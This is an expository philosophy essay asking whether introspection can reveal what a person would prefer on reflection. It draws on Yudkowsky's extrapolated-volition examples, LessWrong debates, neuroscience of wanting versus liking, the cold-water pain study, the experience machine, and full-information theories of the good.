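# Whether introspection can tell a person what they would prefer on reflection

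## The question and the argument behind it

Introspection is whatever way a person has, and other people lack, of learning about that person's present mental states. People rely on it when they ask themselves what they want, and they usually treat the answer as final. Some philosophers and decision theorists disagree, because they reserve the word "preference" for what a person would favour with more knowledge and thought, and introspection cannot reveal the result of thinking a person has not yet done. Whether they are right is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge, but the answer depends partly on what a preference is.

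*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful artificial intelligence ought to aim at, describes a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of A his "decision" and uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants B. A friend who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A would be doing what he asked but, in Yudkowsky's view, would not be helping him.

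Yudkowsky describes the problem with Fred's choice of box A in four ways. Fred is disappointed on opening A and would have been happier opening B. An observer could predict that Fred would regret choosing A but be satisfied with B. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and A was only his guess about which box that was. And if Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. The example is easy because all four descriptions favour B. In other cases, they can favour different choices. A person may be happier with an outcome they would have refused even with full information, and may regret a choice for reasons unrelated to anything they have learned.

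Suppose Fred examines his wish for box A as carefully as he can. He finds a belief that the diamond is in A, a desire for the diamond, and perhaps some pleasure at the thought of opening the box. He may describe all of this correctly and still not know that he would choose B if he knew more, because he lacks a fact about the boxes, which he can't learn by examining his own mind. Yudkowsky remarks that "there isn't a little display built into the back of your neck" to show a person's volition. Someone has to work it out from knowledge of both the person and the world.

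A person may lack a piece of reasoning rather than a fact about the outside world. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. The result of that reasoning is as absent from their present mind as the diamond's location is from Fred's.

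A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. A person's *present preference* is the ranking they hold now, with their current information and habits of thought. Their *extrapolated preference* is the ranking they would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and had reflected as they would wish to. Fred's present preference is for A over B, but his extrapolated preference is for B over A. *Liking* is the pleasure or displeasure an outcome gives while the person experiences it, so Fred can neither like nor dislike what is in a box until he opens it. Before then, he has an *imagined reaction*, which is a feeling he has now when he pictures an outcome that is not present. A *self-report* is a person's statement of what they want, like or prefer, or why. It usually draws on introspection, but people can misdescribe what they find or say what their listener hopes to hear.

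### Where the question arose

The idea that a person's good is what they would desire with better information is much older than Yudkowsky's essay. Henry Sidgwick discussed a version of it in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and in the later twentieth century John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed theories that give weight to what a person would want if fully informed and thinking clearly. These theories are about value, but they have a consequence for self-knowledge. If such a theory is right, even a perfectly candid person may be badly placed to say what is good for them.

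From 2009 onwards, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued over the narrower question of whether people can be wrong about what they want. The thread *post your utility function* was a request for readers' utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much a person prefers it. One participant noted how few people had posted theirs. Another said that they could not write down their own wave function (the description quantum mechanics gives of a physical system) either, and that this did not mean they lacked one. The comparison shows that failing to state a utility function does not prove that one has none, but it gives no positive reason to believe that one exists. A third participant doubted that it does, arguing that people have positive and negative feelings at the same time, and that these sometimes conflict,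 so one number cannot represent them. Contributors also disagreed about whether a question about preference has a correct answer distinct from any answer the person gives.

Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, argued that people can be wrong about what they will like but never about what they want. Sotala was replying to Wei Dai, who had suggested that people who reject wireheading, the direct stimulation of a brain to produce pleasure, might prefer it if they knew what it felt like. According to Sotala, someone who did not want a thing, tried it and then wanted it was not mistaken earlier, because the experience altered their brain and so changed their preference. Sotala gave the example of a person rewired to feel excruciating pain and also to seek to remain in that state. The victim would then fight to continue, but few people would conclude that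 the victim had been mistaken beforehand in not wanting it.

Dai's answer relied on the difference between informing a person and altering them. Suppose you face two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream and choose the red one only because you like red. An adviser predicts that you would choose the blue if you knew how both tasted. Dai thought you should then switch. Sotala agreed, but said that the information helps you satisfy a preference for good ice cream that you had all along. Since both would choose the blue ice cream, much of their disagreement is about which ranking to call a "preference".

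Dai also listed ways in which wants can change. He proposed accepting changes that come from resolving a logical uncertainty, updating on new evidence or correcting a past error of reasoning. He rejected changes that come from brain damage or a new error of reasoning, and thought that forgetting and deliberate modification depend on the case. On this scheme the rewired victim is no counterexample, because knowing what the pain was like would not by itself make anyone want it. The defence works only if a person can learn what an experience feels like without changing in other ways, which Sotala doubted. A person who remembers bliss has an abstract record of it and whatever longing, sorrow or indifference that record evokes, but does not feel the bliss again.

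Another commenter challenged Sotala with a more everyday example. A man does not want to try sushi, gives in to a friend, and from then on eats it all the time. In ordinary speech, he can say that he had been mistaken. A further reply was that his mistake lay in expecting to find sushi disgusting. Someone who refuses wireheading makes no such mistake, because they correctly expect to enjoy it immensely. The reply seems to give the best account of the sushi case, and Sotala can accept it, since the mistake is about liking. But even if a later want never shows that an earlier one was mistaken, Sotala's argument about change leaves open whether someone can hold a false belief about a want they have now.

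### The argument

The considerations on Yudkowsky's and Dai's side combine into an argument with four premises.

1. What a person prefers, in the sense at issue, is what they would prefer after extrapolation.
2. Introspection yields only present judgments and feelings, including feelings about imagined outcomes.
3. These judgments and feelings can differ from the extrapolated preference.
4. Introspection alone cannot tell when they differ.

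Therefore introspection cannot identify a person's preferences.

Premise 1 sets what the argument means by "preference". Someone who reserves the word for present wants, as Sotala does, will reject this premise, but the other three still support a conclusion about extrapolated preferences, whatever they are called. To reject that conclusion too, a critic has to deny either that there is any definite fact about what a person would prefer after extrapolation or that such a fact bears on what the person should do.

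Premise 2 comes close to following from the definition of introspection. A woman who pictures retirement by the sea and feels pleasure has learned something about how the picture affects her today, but she has not observed her retirement. One can doubt the premise only if finding out what one wants partly involves making up one's mind, because introspection would then do more than reveal wants that already existed.

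Fred's case is enough to establish premise 3, which requires only one example. The premise does not specify how often present and extrapolated preferences differ.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Compare Fred with a second man whose beliefs, desires and feelings are exactly like his, but whose diamond really is in box A. A method that takes only inner states as its input must return the same verdict for both men, so it will be wrong about one of them. The comparison is sound, but it shows only that introspection can mislead without any inner sign of error. People can still learn by looking that there are apples in a bowl, even though a good wax apple looks exactly like a real one. Nor does the comparison show that signs of error are always missing. Fred may notice that he is guessing, since this is a present state open to introspection. He would then know that his choice of A is shaky,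 though not that B is the better box.

For some outcomes, introspection may offer almost no guidance. *Preferences are confusing*, a post on how people know their own tastes, considers someone who has never eaten fresh durian, a fruit. It claims that when a food is new in the relevant sensory respects, introspection alone will hardly predict whether a person will like it more accurately than a simple baseline, the percentage of foods they have liked in the past. If that figure is 80 per cent, a person who puts their chance of liking durian at 80 per cent may be well calibrated yet know nothing about durian in particular. The post presents this claim as plausible but does not support it with an experiment. The claim also concerns only liking, one of several things a person might weigh on reflection, and it does not cover familiar foods, for which people have much more memory to draw on.

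### Identifying a preference and having evidence of it

The conclusion is narrow because it uses the verb "identify". Introspection identifies a preference if a person can settle, from introspection alone, which of two outcomes they would prefer after extrapolation. It is evidence of that preference if what the person finds is more probable when they have the extrapolated preference than when they do not, which is a much weaker condition. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, can be anywhere from barely above one to enormous. A falling barometer, for example, is useful evidence of rain even though it does not settle whether it will rain. Premises 3 and 4 allow that introspection sometimes errs and that the error can escape notice, but neither implies that it errs often. The argument therefore does not establish how strong introspective evidence is.

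Whether Fred's inclination towards box A is evidence of what he would choose with full knowledge depends on where the inclination came from. If he picked A blindly, it is no evidence, because it has no connection to where the diamond is. If he had glimpsed something glittering near A, and such glimpses are right more often than not, it would be some evidence, even though it would mislead him on this occasion. Either way, his discovery that he wants a diamond is strong evidence that he would prefer whichever box holds one. A person can therefore learn what he wants through introspection without learning much about how to get it.

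A person's present wishes can bear on matters they do not understand. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to contain. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer would probably depend on how his life went. Yudkowsky calls such difficulties distance (how hard the result would be to explain to the present person), spread (how unpredictable it is) and muddle (how inconsistent it is). Yet Fred would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

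A passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy appears to contradict the argument, but it is compatible with premise 4 if introspection works together with other means of discovery. The passage discusses people who have no complete ranking of their options. In some cases the gap comes from a lack of knowledge or reflection and can be filled in only one way. Behind the incomplete ranking there may then be a complete one that the person can reach through "observation, introspection, logical inference, or some other means of discovery". A person can look inward, learn something, reason about it and look inward again, and this process may identify a preference that no single look could. The harder case for the argument is someone who has never asked themselves which of two holidays they would rather take, and who finds a clear answer as soon as they do. Anyone who counts this as identification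 by introspection alone needs to explain how the person can tell it apart from a case in which one more fact about the holidays would reverse the answer.

The conclusion also does not give authority to someone else. Yudkowsky holds that in everyday life a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. An outsider's guess about what Fred would want on reflection can easily be worse than Fred's own.

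The section "What a person would prefer on reflection" examines premise 1, which depends on what extrapolation involves and whether it has a definite result. Before that, "Liking, wanting, endorsing and preferring" distinguishes the states that the everyday word "want" can refer to. "How people know what they want" examines premise 2, and "How accurate reports of present preference are" covers whether introspection is accurate even about present states. "Imagined reactions as evidence" is relevant to premises 3 and 4 because it covers how far feelings about absent outcomes are mistaken and whether people can notice the mistakes. "What happens when people learn more and reconsider" presents direct evidence on premise 3, from studies in which people receive new information or time to deliberate. The argument leaves open how strongly a person's answer should count, which "How much evidence a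 self-report gives" discusses.

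## Liking, wanting, endorsing and preferring

People use "want" for several states, and someone who introspects about what they want may find any of them. Liking lasts only as long as the experience itself. *Wanting* is the motivational pull towards an outcome. The person may notice it as an urge or a craving, and an observer can measure it by how hard the person works for the outcome. *Endorsement* is a person's considered approval of one of their own desires, so it concerns the desire rather than the outcome. A preference compares at least two outcomes, whereas a person can like or want a single thing on its own.

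Each of these states can occur without the others. A man who overhears a tune may like it before he has wanted it, compared it with silence or formed any opinion of his own taste. A woman making her will may prefer that her money go to one charity rather than another, even though she will not be alive to like the result, feels no urge to give to either and has never asked herself whether she endorses her own wishes. A student may endorse his standing desire to study on an evening when he feels no urge to study, would not like it and would prefer to go out.

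One example of wanting without liking or endorsing comes from a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who commented on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, an essay by the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor Yvain. The reader explained that people with the disorder may have to touch a red dish every time they go out of the back door, with a nagging doubt that their mother will die if they don't, even though they know the dish makes no difference. Both the compulsion and the attempt to satisfy it are uncomfortable.

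Milder gaps between wanting and liking are common. Yvain's *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* traces them to the way rewards shape habits. Someone who has only ever eaten popcorn in cinemas may crave it there but not at a used-car dealership. A beginner at golf who plays badly except for the odd good hole may keep playing without enjoying it, because occasional, unpredictable rewards are especially good at sustaining a habit. A person may browse the internet for half an hour when a book they are really enjoying is a ten-second walk away.

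Yvain concluded that talk of "preferences" oversimplifies such cases. One reader saw nothing strange in a preference for popcorn that depends on where a person is. That seems right, since popcorn in a cinema and popcorn at a car dealership are different outcomes, and a person can rank them differently. This reasoning does not explain the book example, in which the same person, at the same moment, feels drawn to one activity and expects to enjoy the other more. Another reader replied that people still have to form some idea of what to make of the future, even if human psychology does not supply one.

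### Wanting and liking in the brain

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they believed this too, until rat experiments led by Berridge contradicted it.

The experimenters needed a measure of liking that was not also a measure of wanting. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that they could not simply weigh what an animal eats, because the animal has to approach the food and start eating, which takes motivation as well as pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues instead put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watched its face. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats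 react in similar ways.

Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking, as would be expected if dopamine produced pleasure. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine supply to two regions involved in reward, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted normally to a sweet solution in the mouth. Their reactions could also change, which showed that they were not fixed reflexes. The rats gaped at the sweet taste after being trained to dislike it, and a drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their lip-licking at a different sweet taste.

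Wanting can also increase without liking. When experimenters stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but did not show more signs of liking it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, attributes liking to a network of small "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting opioids and some related chemicals into a hotspot doubled or tripled the signs of liking. Injecting dopamine into a hotspot, or the same opioids just outside it, increased only wanting.

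How much of this carries over to people depends partly on what the words mean. Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means brain processes detectable in behaviour, with or without a conscious feeling. A rat's facial reaction to sugar is evidence of such a process, but the rat cannot report how the sugar feels. People can, and their reports mostly fit the distinction between wanting and liking. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, but not how much they said they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about them. Some newer medicines for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and 15 per cent or more of patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. These patients do not seem to get more pleasure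 from the activities, and the compulsions typically decline when they reduce or stop the medication.

Some of the human evidence is less clear. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* reports that people with that condition had more wanting than a comparison group but no more liking. The researchers had expected the difference in wanting to grow as the material became more explicit, but it didn't. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Edmund Rolls's rival theory that a single specification of a reward makes an animal both work to obtain it and respond with emotion when it arrives, which is efficient because the genes need to specify each goal only once. This would explain why wanting and liking usually occur together. But two responses with a common origin can still occur separately, and the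 behaviour of the dopamine-depleted rats is hard to explain unless the mechanisms are at least partly separate.

Some wanting seems to be undetectable by introspection. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for cocaine and another for saline. On one day, the dose was so low that the users felt nothing and called both buttons worthless. They pressed the cocaine button more, but often insisted that they had sampled the two equally. In another experiment, thirsty people poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, after being shown happy faces than after neutral ones. The happy faces appeared too briefly for people to notice them, and their reported mood did not change. The stimuli in both experiments were faint, and ordinary cravings are much easier to notice. Robinson and Berridge also cite a meta-analysis in which a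 one-unit rise in measures of craving and of exposure to drug cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

Berridge separates this pull from "cognitive" wanting, a desire for a goal, based on memories and expectations of what an action will bring. Usually the pull adds urgency to the goal. In addiction, a person may sincerely want to quit, expect little pleasure from the drug and still feel intense urges for it, months or years after stopping. They may well prefer, at present, to abstain. If the theory is right, such an urge is evidence of how their dopamine system reacts to reminders of the drug, but only weak evidence of whether they prefer a life with the drug to one without it.

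### Pleasure felt, remembered and chosen

A person who tries to choose by liking alone has to rely on memory, because the earlier pleasure or pain is over. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested how people choose from such memories. In two trials, 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then for 30 seconds more while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C, which most students still found unpleasant. The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the two to repeat.

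The experimenters also varied the order of the trials and which hand went with which.

During each trial, the students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. At 60 seconds the average ratings were almost the same, 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the long trial involved all the pain of the short trial and more. Even so, 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose to repeat the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who had felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five the long one. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial, so rating the pain does not explain the result.

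The experiment measured pain felt, pain remembered and choice separately. The dial readings showed that the students suffered more in the long trial, but most of them remembered suffering less in it, and they even tended to recall the water as less cold at its worst. Their choices followed their memory of the discomfort, with a correlation of 0.80 between choice and remembered discomfort and only 0.16 between choice and remembered duration. On average they judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this fact when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier studies, where people judged an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and gave its length little weight.

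Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. No student mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and one, after comparing the durations, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". The researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water. One could object that it is reasonable to care how an episode ends or what memory it leaves. The experimenters could have tested this by showing the students their own dial readings and letting them choose again, but they did not. The result therefore shows that a person's present preference can favour the more painful experience, but it does not show what the students would have preferred on reflection.

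### The experience machine

The students probably thought they were choosing the less unpleasant trial. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974, however, people turn down a life they expect to like more. They are offered a machine that can give them any experience they desire, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. In Nozick's later version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the choice lasts for life, trustworthy beings provide the machines, and users forget that they plugged in. In two surveys, 84 and 71 per cent of respondents refused the machine.

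Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. If people refuse a more pleasant life in order to stay in contact with reality, they seem to value something besides pleasure. But some people refuse because they doubt they would get the pleasure, and their refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism. Dan Weijers, who conducted the survey with the 84 per cent figure, found that about a third of those who refused had rejected the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

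Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your entire life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to unplug. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine when the real life on offer was in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13 per cent who chose reality in the prison version, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

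De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to favour an option because it leaves things as they are. If people stay wherever they believe they already are, whether in reality or in a machine, a refusal to plug in is weak evidence about the value of reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, also mentions aversion to risk. But the machine was the status quo in both of his versions, and the share who left it rose from 13 to 50 per cent when the alternative was pleasant, so status quo bias cannot explain the whole pattern. Some people may also have stayed because leaving the machine might mean losing everyone they knew.

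Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the question by asking 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. About 55 per cent recommended the machine. Rowland reused the scenario but made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 respondents recommended the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed, because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked respondents to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent respondents should also have split about evenly between the two answers. On Rowland's reading, many people value both pleasure and reality, and will give up reality for a large enough gain in pleasure.

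Status quo bias weakens the argument against hedonism more than it weakens the distinction between liking and preferring. Someone who accepts the thought experiment's terms and refuses the experience machine only because it would be a change still prefers the life they expect to like less, so their present preference differs from their expected liking. The bias matters when we ask what they would prefer on reflection. If they would also refuse to leave the machine for reality, their answer depends on where they start, and they may not be able to infer this from the reluctance they feel.

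### The sister on Mars

A hedonist about motivation can reply that people refuse the machine because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant now. A participant in a LessWrong discussion described a choice that challenges this reply. A powerful being offers you a choice between your sister living well on Mars, where you never hear from her again, and your sister dying and a chatbot without feelings impersonating her in happy weekly conversations. You will forget the choice as soon as you make it. The participant would choose Mars without hesitation, although the chatbot would give them more pleasure for years.

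Another participant argued that this choice, too, is about the chooser's own experience. On this view, you compare your present reactions to two mental pictures, rather than the two futures themselves, and the picture of your sister's death hurts more. By choosing Mars, you avoid that pain and feel altruistic for the brief time before you forget. The participant compared people to thermostats, which respond only to a mismatch between a sensor reading and a setting, while only the maker has any purpose concerning the room. The participant also noted that the chooser had not asked whether the sister would rather die than live stranded on Mars.

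The chooser agreed that they evaluate outcomes through a feeling but denied that they are evaluating the feeling itself. A person can think about tomorrow's weather only by having thoughts, yet those thoughts are about the weather. Similarly, someone can judge through dread that a sister's death would be the worse outcome. A third participant asked whether the critic's argument implied that all human knowledge is also about the mind. The critic replied that knowledge can exist in mechanical form without a person, whereas "preference" is only a label that brains attach to behaviour. This reply replaces the claim that preferences are about experience with the more radical claim that there are no preferences.

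Suppose the being also offers a pill that makes the thought of the sister's death painless. If the chooser only wanted to avoid that pain, they should take the pill and then pick the chatbot. Many people would presumably refuse, and the obvious explanation is that the pill does nothing for the sister. The critic could say that the thought of taking the pill is painful too. But if every choice counts as avoiding some pain, the theory no longer predicts what anyone will choose. The chooser similarly complained that the critic's claim, to the extent that it was true, was a tautology.

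The point about asking the sister still holds. Even a feeling that is about her can rest on a poor understanding of her situation. The chooser had assumed that life on Mars would be bearable for her, and said they would choose differently if it were not. Through introspection, they could learn how much they dreaded her death, but not whether she would want to live there.

### Which desires count

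People also have desires that they would rather not have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt called a desire to do or have something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. His unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. A willing addict takes the same drug but is content to want it. Counting doses would not distinguish the two. Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain, so the craving moves him against his will. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support as well.

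Yvain's essay *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* is about people whose behaviour conflicts with their stated aims. The economist Bryan Caplan suspects that most talk of self-control problems is an attempt to look good. A man who has lost his family through drink gets some pity if he calls himself a fool, but horrified looks if he admits that he likes whiskey better. Yvain calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, which holds that the drinker really wants to stop. Yvain answers the charge of pretence by reporting that he fully believes he would rather study than browse the internet, and that he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone.

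A cynic can answer that people deceive others best when they have first deceived themselves. Yvain accepts this, but argues that the two theories then describe the same facts. On both, unconscious processes determine what the drinker does and conscious ones determine what he believes and says, so the theories differ only over which to call his real preference. Yvain sides with the conscious mind because it has experiences, can reason and takes account of morality. These are reasons to care more about what the conscious mind wants, but they do not show that it would still want the same things after learning and thinking more.

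Several readers doubted that behaviour is a good guide to preference or that conflict requires two parts of a mind. Caplan had argued that compulsive hand-washing is a preference, because a person would stop if threatened with a gun. One reader replied that the same threat could get a person with a broken foot up a flight of stairs, which would not show that the foot is fine. Another said he procrastinates because he wants to have done his homework but does not want to experience doing it. Both desires are conscious and sincere, but they concern different times.

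Wei Dai objects to siding with the conscious mind because its values are unstable. His post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes an imaginary agent with two parts. The "master" represents the unconscious and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" represents the conscious mind, which seeks pleasure, avoids pain and pursues whatever other aims the master gives it. The slave controls what the agent says and does, while the master can only reward it, punish it and alter its aims, normally without its knowledge. For example, a number theorist may suddenly decide abstract mathematics is a waste of time and take up politics and philanthropy, unaware that the master has changed the slave's aims to gain status and power.

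Such an agent can honestly say that it loves mathematics for its own sake, or that it wants power only to help others, and still lose interest in helping once its power is secure. Its introspection may be accurate each time, but it will not reveal where the aims came from or how long they will last.

Dai considers three answers to the question of whose preferences count. The first treats the agent as a whole, so the master's values are basic and the slave's are means to them, like a subroutine's subgoal in a larger program. The second counts only the slave's values, because only the slave is supposed to be conscious, but the result would then depend on when someone asked. The third is a compromise between the two, though Dai was not sure he understood the rationale for one. A reader questioned the worry about randomness, because people often love someone they met by chance and still love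 them on reflection. This is a good reply to the complaint that an aim has an arbitrary origin, but a weaker one when the aim is short-lived.

Other details of the model are doubtful. The same reader thought a master seeking status would be unlikely to choose mathematics, because too few people gain status from it, and said that a master able to withhold pain whenever that served its interests would have made torture painless. Dai offers only a toy model, which he says leaves out akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best. The conscious part of his agent controls action, so his model suits the mathematician whose stated aims change. In Yvain's account the unconscious controls action, which suits the drinker who acts against his stated aims.

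How much introspection can tell the agent depends on whose values count, because it gives good access to the slave's values, at least as they are today, but almost none to the master's. Another reader asked what the slave would think should be done if it learned about the master, which is close to asking for its extrapolated preference. Dai replied that he did not know.

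## What a person would prefer on reflection

Premise 1 of the argument equates what a person prefers with what they would prefer after extrapolation. Anyone who accepts this premise has to explain what the extrapolation consists of and why it should have a definite result.

The idea starts from cases that few people would dispute. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes a thirsty man who stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged drops the wish after learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. A philosopher who would like to be a lifeguard becomes less keen after learning that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case the later desire looks like an improvement, and the information seems responsible for it. Philosophers call theories built on such cases *full-information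 theories*, or *ideal-adviser theories* if the better-informed self advises the actual one. Most are theories of what is good for a person, but they bear on premise 1 because each has to describe the desires a person would have after learning more.

### Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky

Richard Brandt argued in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that "good" should mean "rational to desire". He called a desire rational if it would survive a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988) describes this process in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of information that could affect the desire, drawing only on the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Brandt excluded rewards, evaluative language, the influence of prestige and artificially induced relaxation. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational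 Desires* that each of these could bring in outside values, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to act on the desire.

On this definition, a desire that no fact can shift is rational. Brandt accepted this, even for desires that resist change only because the person learned them so firmly in early life. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends would then have a rational desire to drink. A defender could answer that the man has not fully taken in the facts, but Sennett replies that this is speculation without independent evidence. He suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that information neither weakens nor strengthens. The objection seems right, because Brandt's test measures how well a desire withstands information, and a craving can withstand it well even if the person doesn't endorse the craving.

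*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) examines Peter Railton's definition of a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of thought. The second "want" is needed because informed and uninformed people need different things. A woman lost in a strange city has good reason to want a map. If she knew every street, she would not need one, but she would want her lost self to want it. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to work on a hard problem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's own life go well.

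The part of Yudkowsky's definition that applies to a single person is what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished they were. Knowing more would have led Fred to choose the right box, and thinking faster stands for any improvement in reasoning, such as doing a week's thinking in a moment. The third condition has no counterpart in Brandt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a case in which Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred rationalises the killing as a way to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates no one. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, provided that this hope would outlast his belief in such beings and grow stronger over the years, and that he would be horrified by his plan if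 he hated less.

The definitions can differ widely on a habitual drinker's craving. On Brandt's definition, the craving is rational if it would persist once the drinker knew all the facts. On Railton's, the verdict depends on whether the drinker's informed self, who may feel the same craving, would want him to have it. On Yudkowsky's, extrapolation can remove the craving if the drinker wishes he were someone without it, even if knowing the facts would not. If he is content with the craving, like Frankfurt's willing addict, only better information or better reasoning could remove it.

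### Why an improved self should have a say

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks a person's desires make things good for that person should want to improve those desires first. He compared this to replacing a watch's battery. People want a watch to work well because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, they would not have that reason to replace the battery. Similarly, Enoch argued, correcting desires makes sense only if they are meant to track some value independent of them.

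Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that the correction is instead meant to show the person what the options are really like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers clean the person's palate between samples, make sure the person is equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. They do this so that the person reacts to the real taste of each flavour. The testers don't need to know the favourite in advance, or to believe that some flavour is best whatever the person thinks of it.

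Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is not really for the thing as it is. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She clearly wants the marriage in one sense, but in another she wants something that marrying him would not give her. Sobel thinks people mean this second sense when they say they did not "really" want something. This is probably the best argument for premise 1, because it gives a reason for the odd-sounding claim that a person's real preference is one they do not yet have.

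The argument supports only part of Yudkowsky's definition. It justifies learning what an option is like, but it gives no reason to change the character of the person choosing. Donald Hubin offers a rival account, on which a person who is disappointed on getting what they thought they wanted never desired it intrinsically (for itself and not for its results). On this view the woman wanted a happy marriage all along and was mistaken only about how to get one, which resembles Sotala's account of the two ice creams. If Hubin is right about a given case, the person could discover by introspection what they want for its own sake, and would need to learn from the world only how to get it.

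Connie Rosati doubts that the informed self has any authority over the actual one. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, retells her example of a person who freely points out friends' faults. To understand how this feels to the friends, the informed self must have empathy. If the actual person lacks empathy, they have no more reason to care what the informed self wants than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Norlin replies that whether people would care what their informed selves wanted is an empirical question. Rosati was unsure how much the objection proved. According to Shemmer, she allowed that the informed self can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person look for a better view.

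Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, even though a person may hold an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motives. Yudkowsky's Fred is a good example, since his hope of losing his hatred is as much a fact about him as the hatred is.

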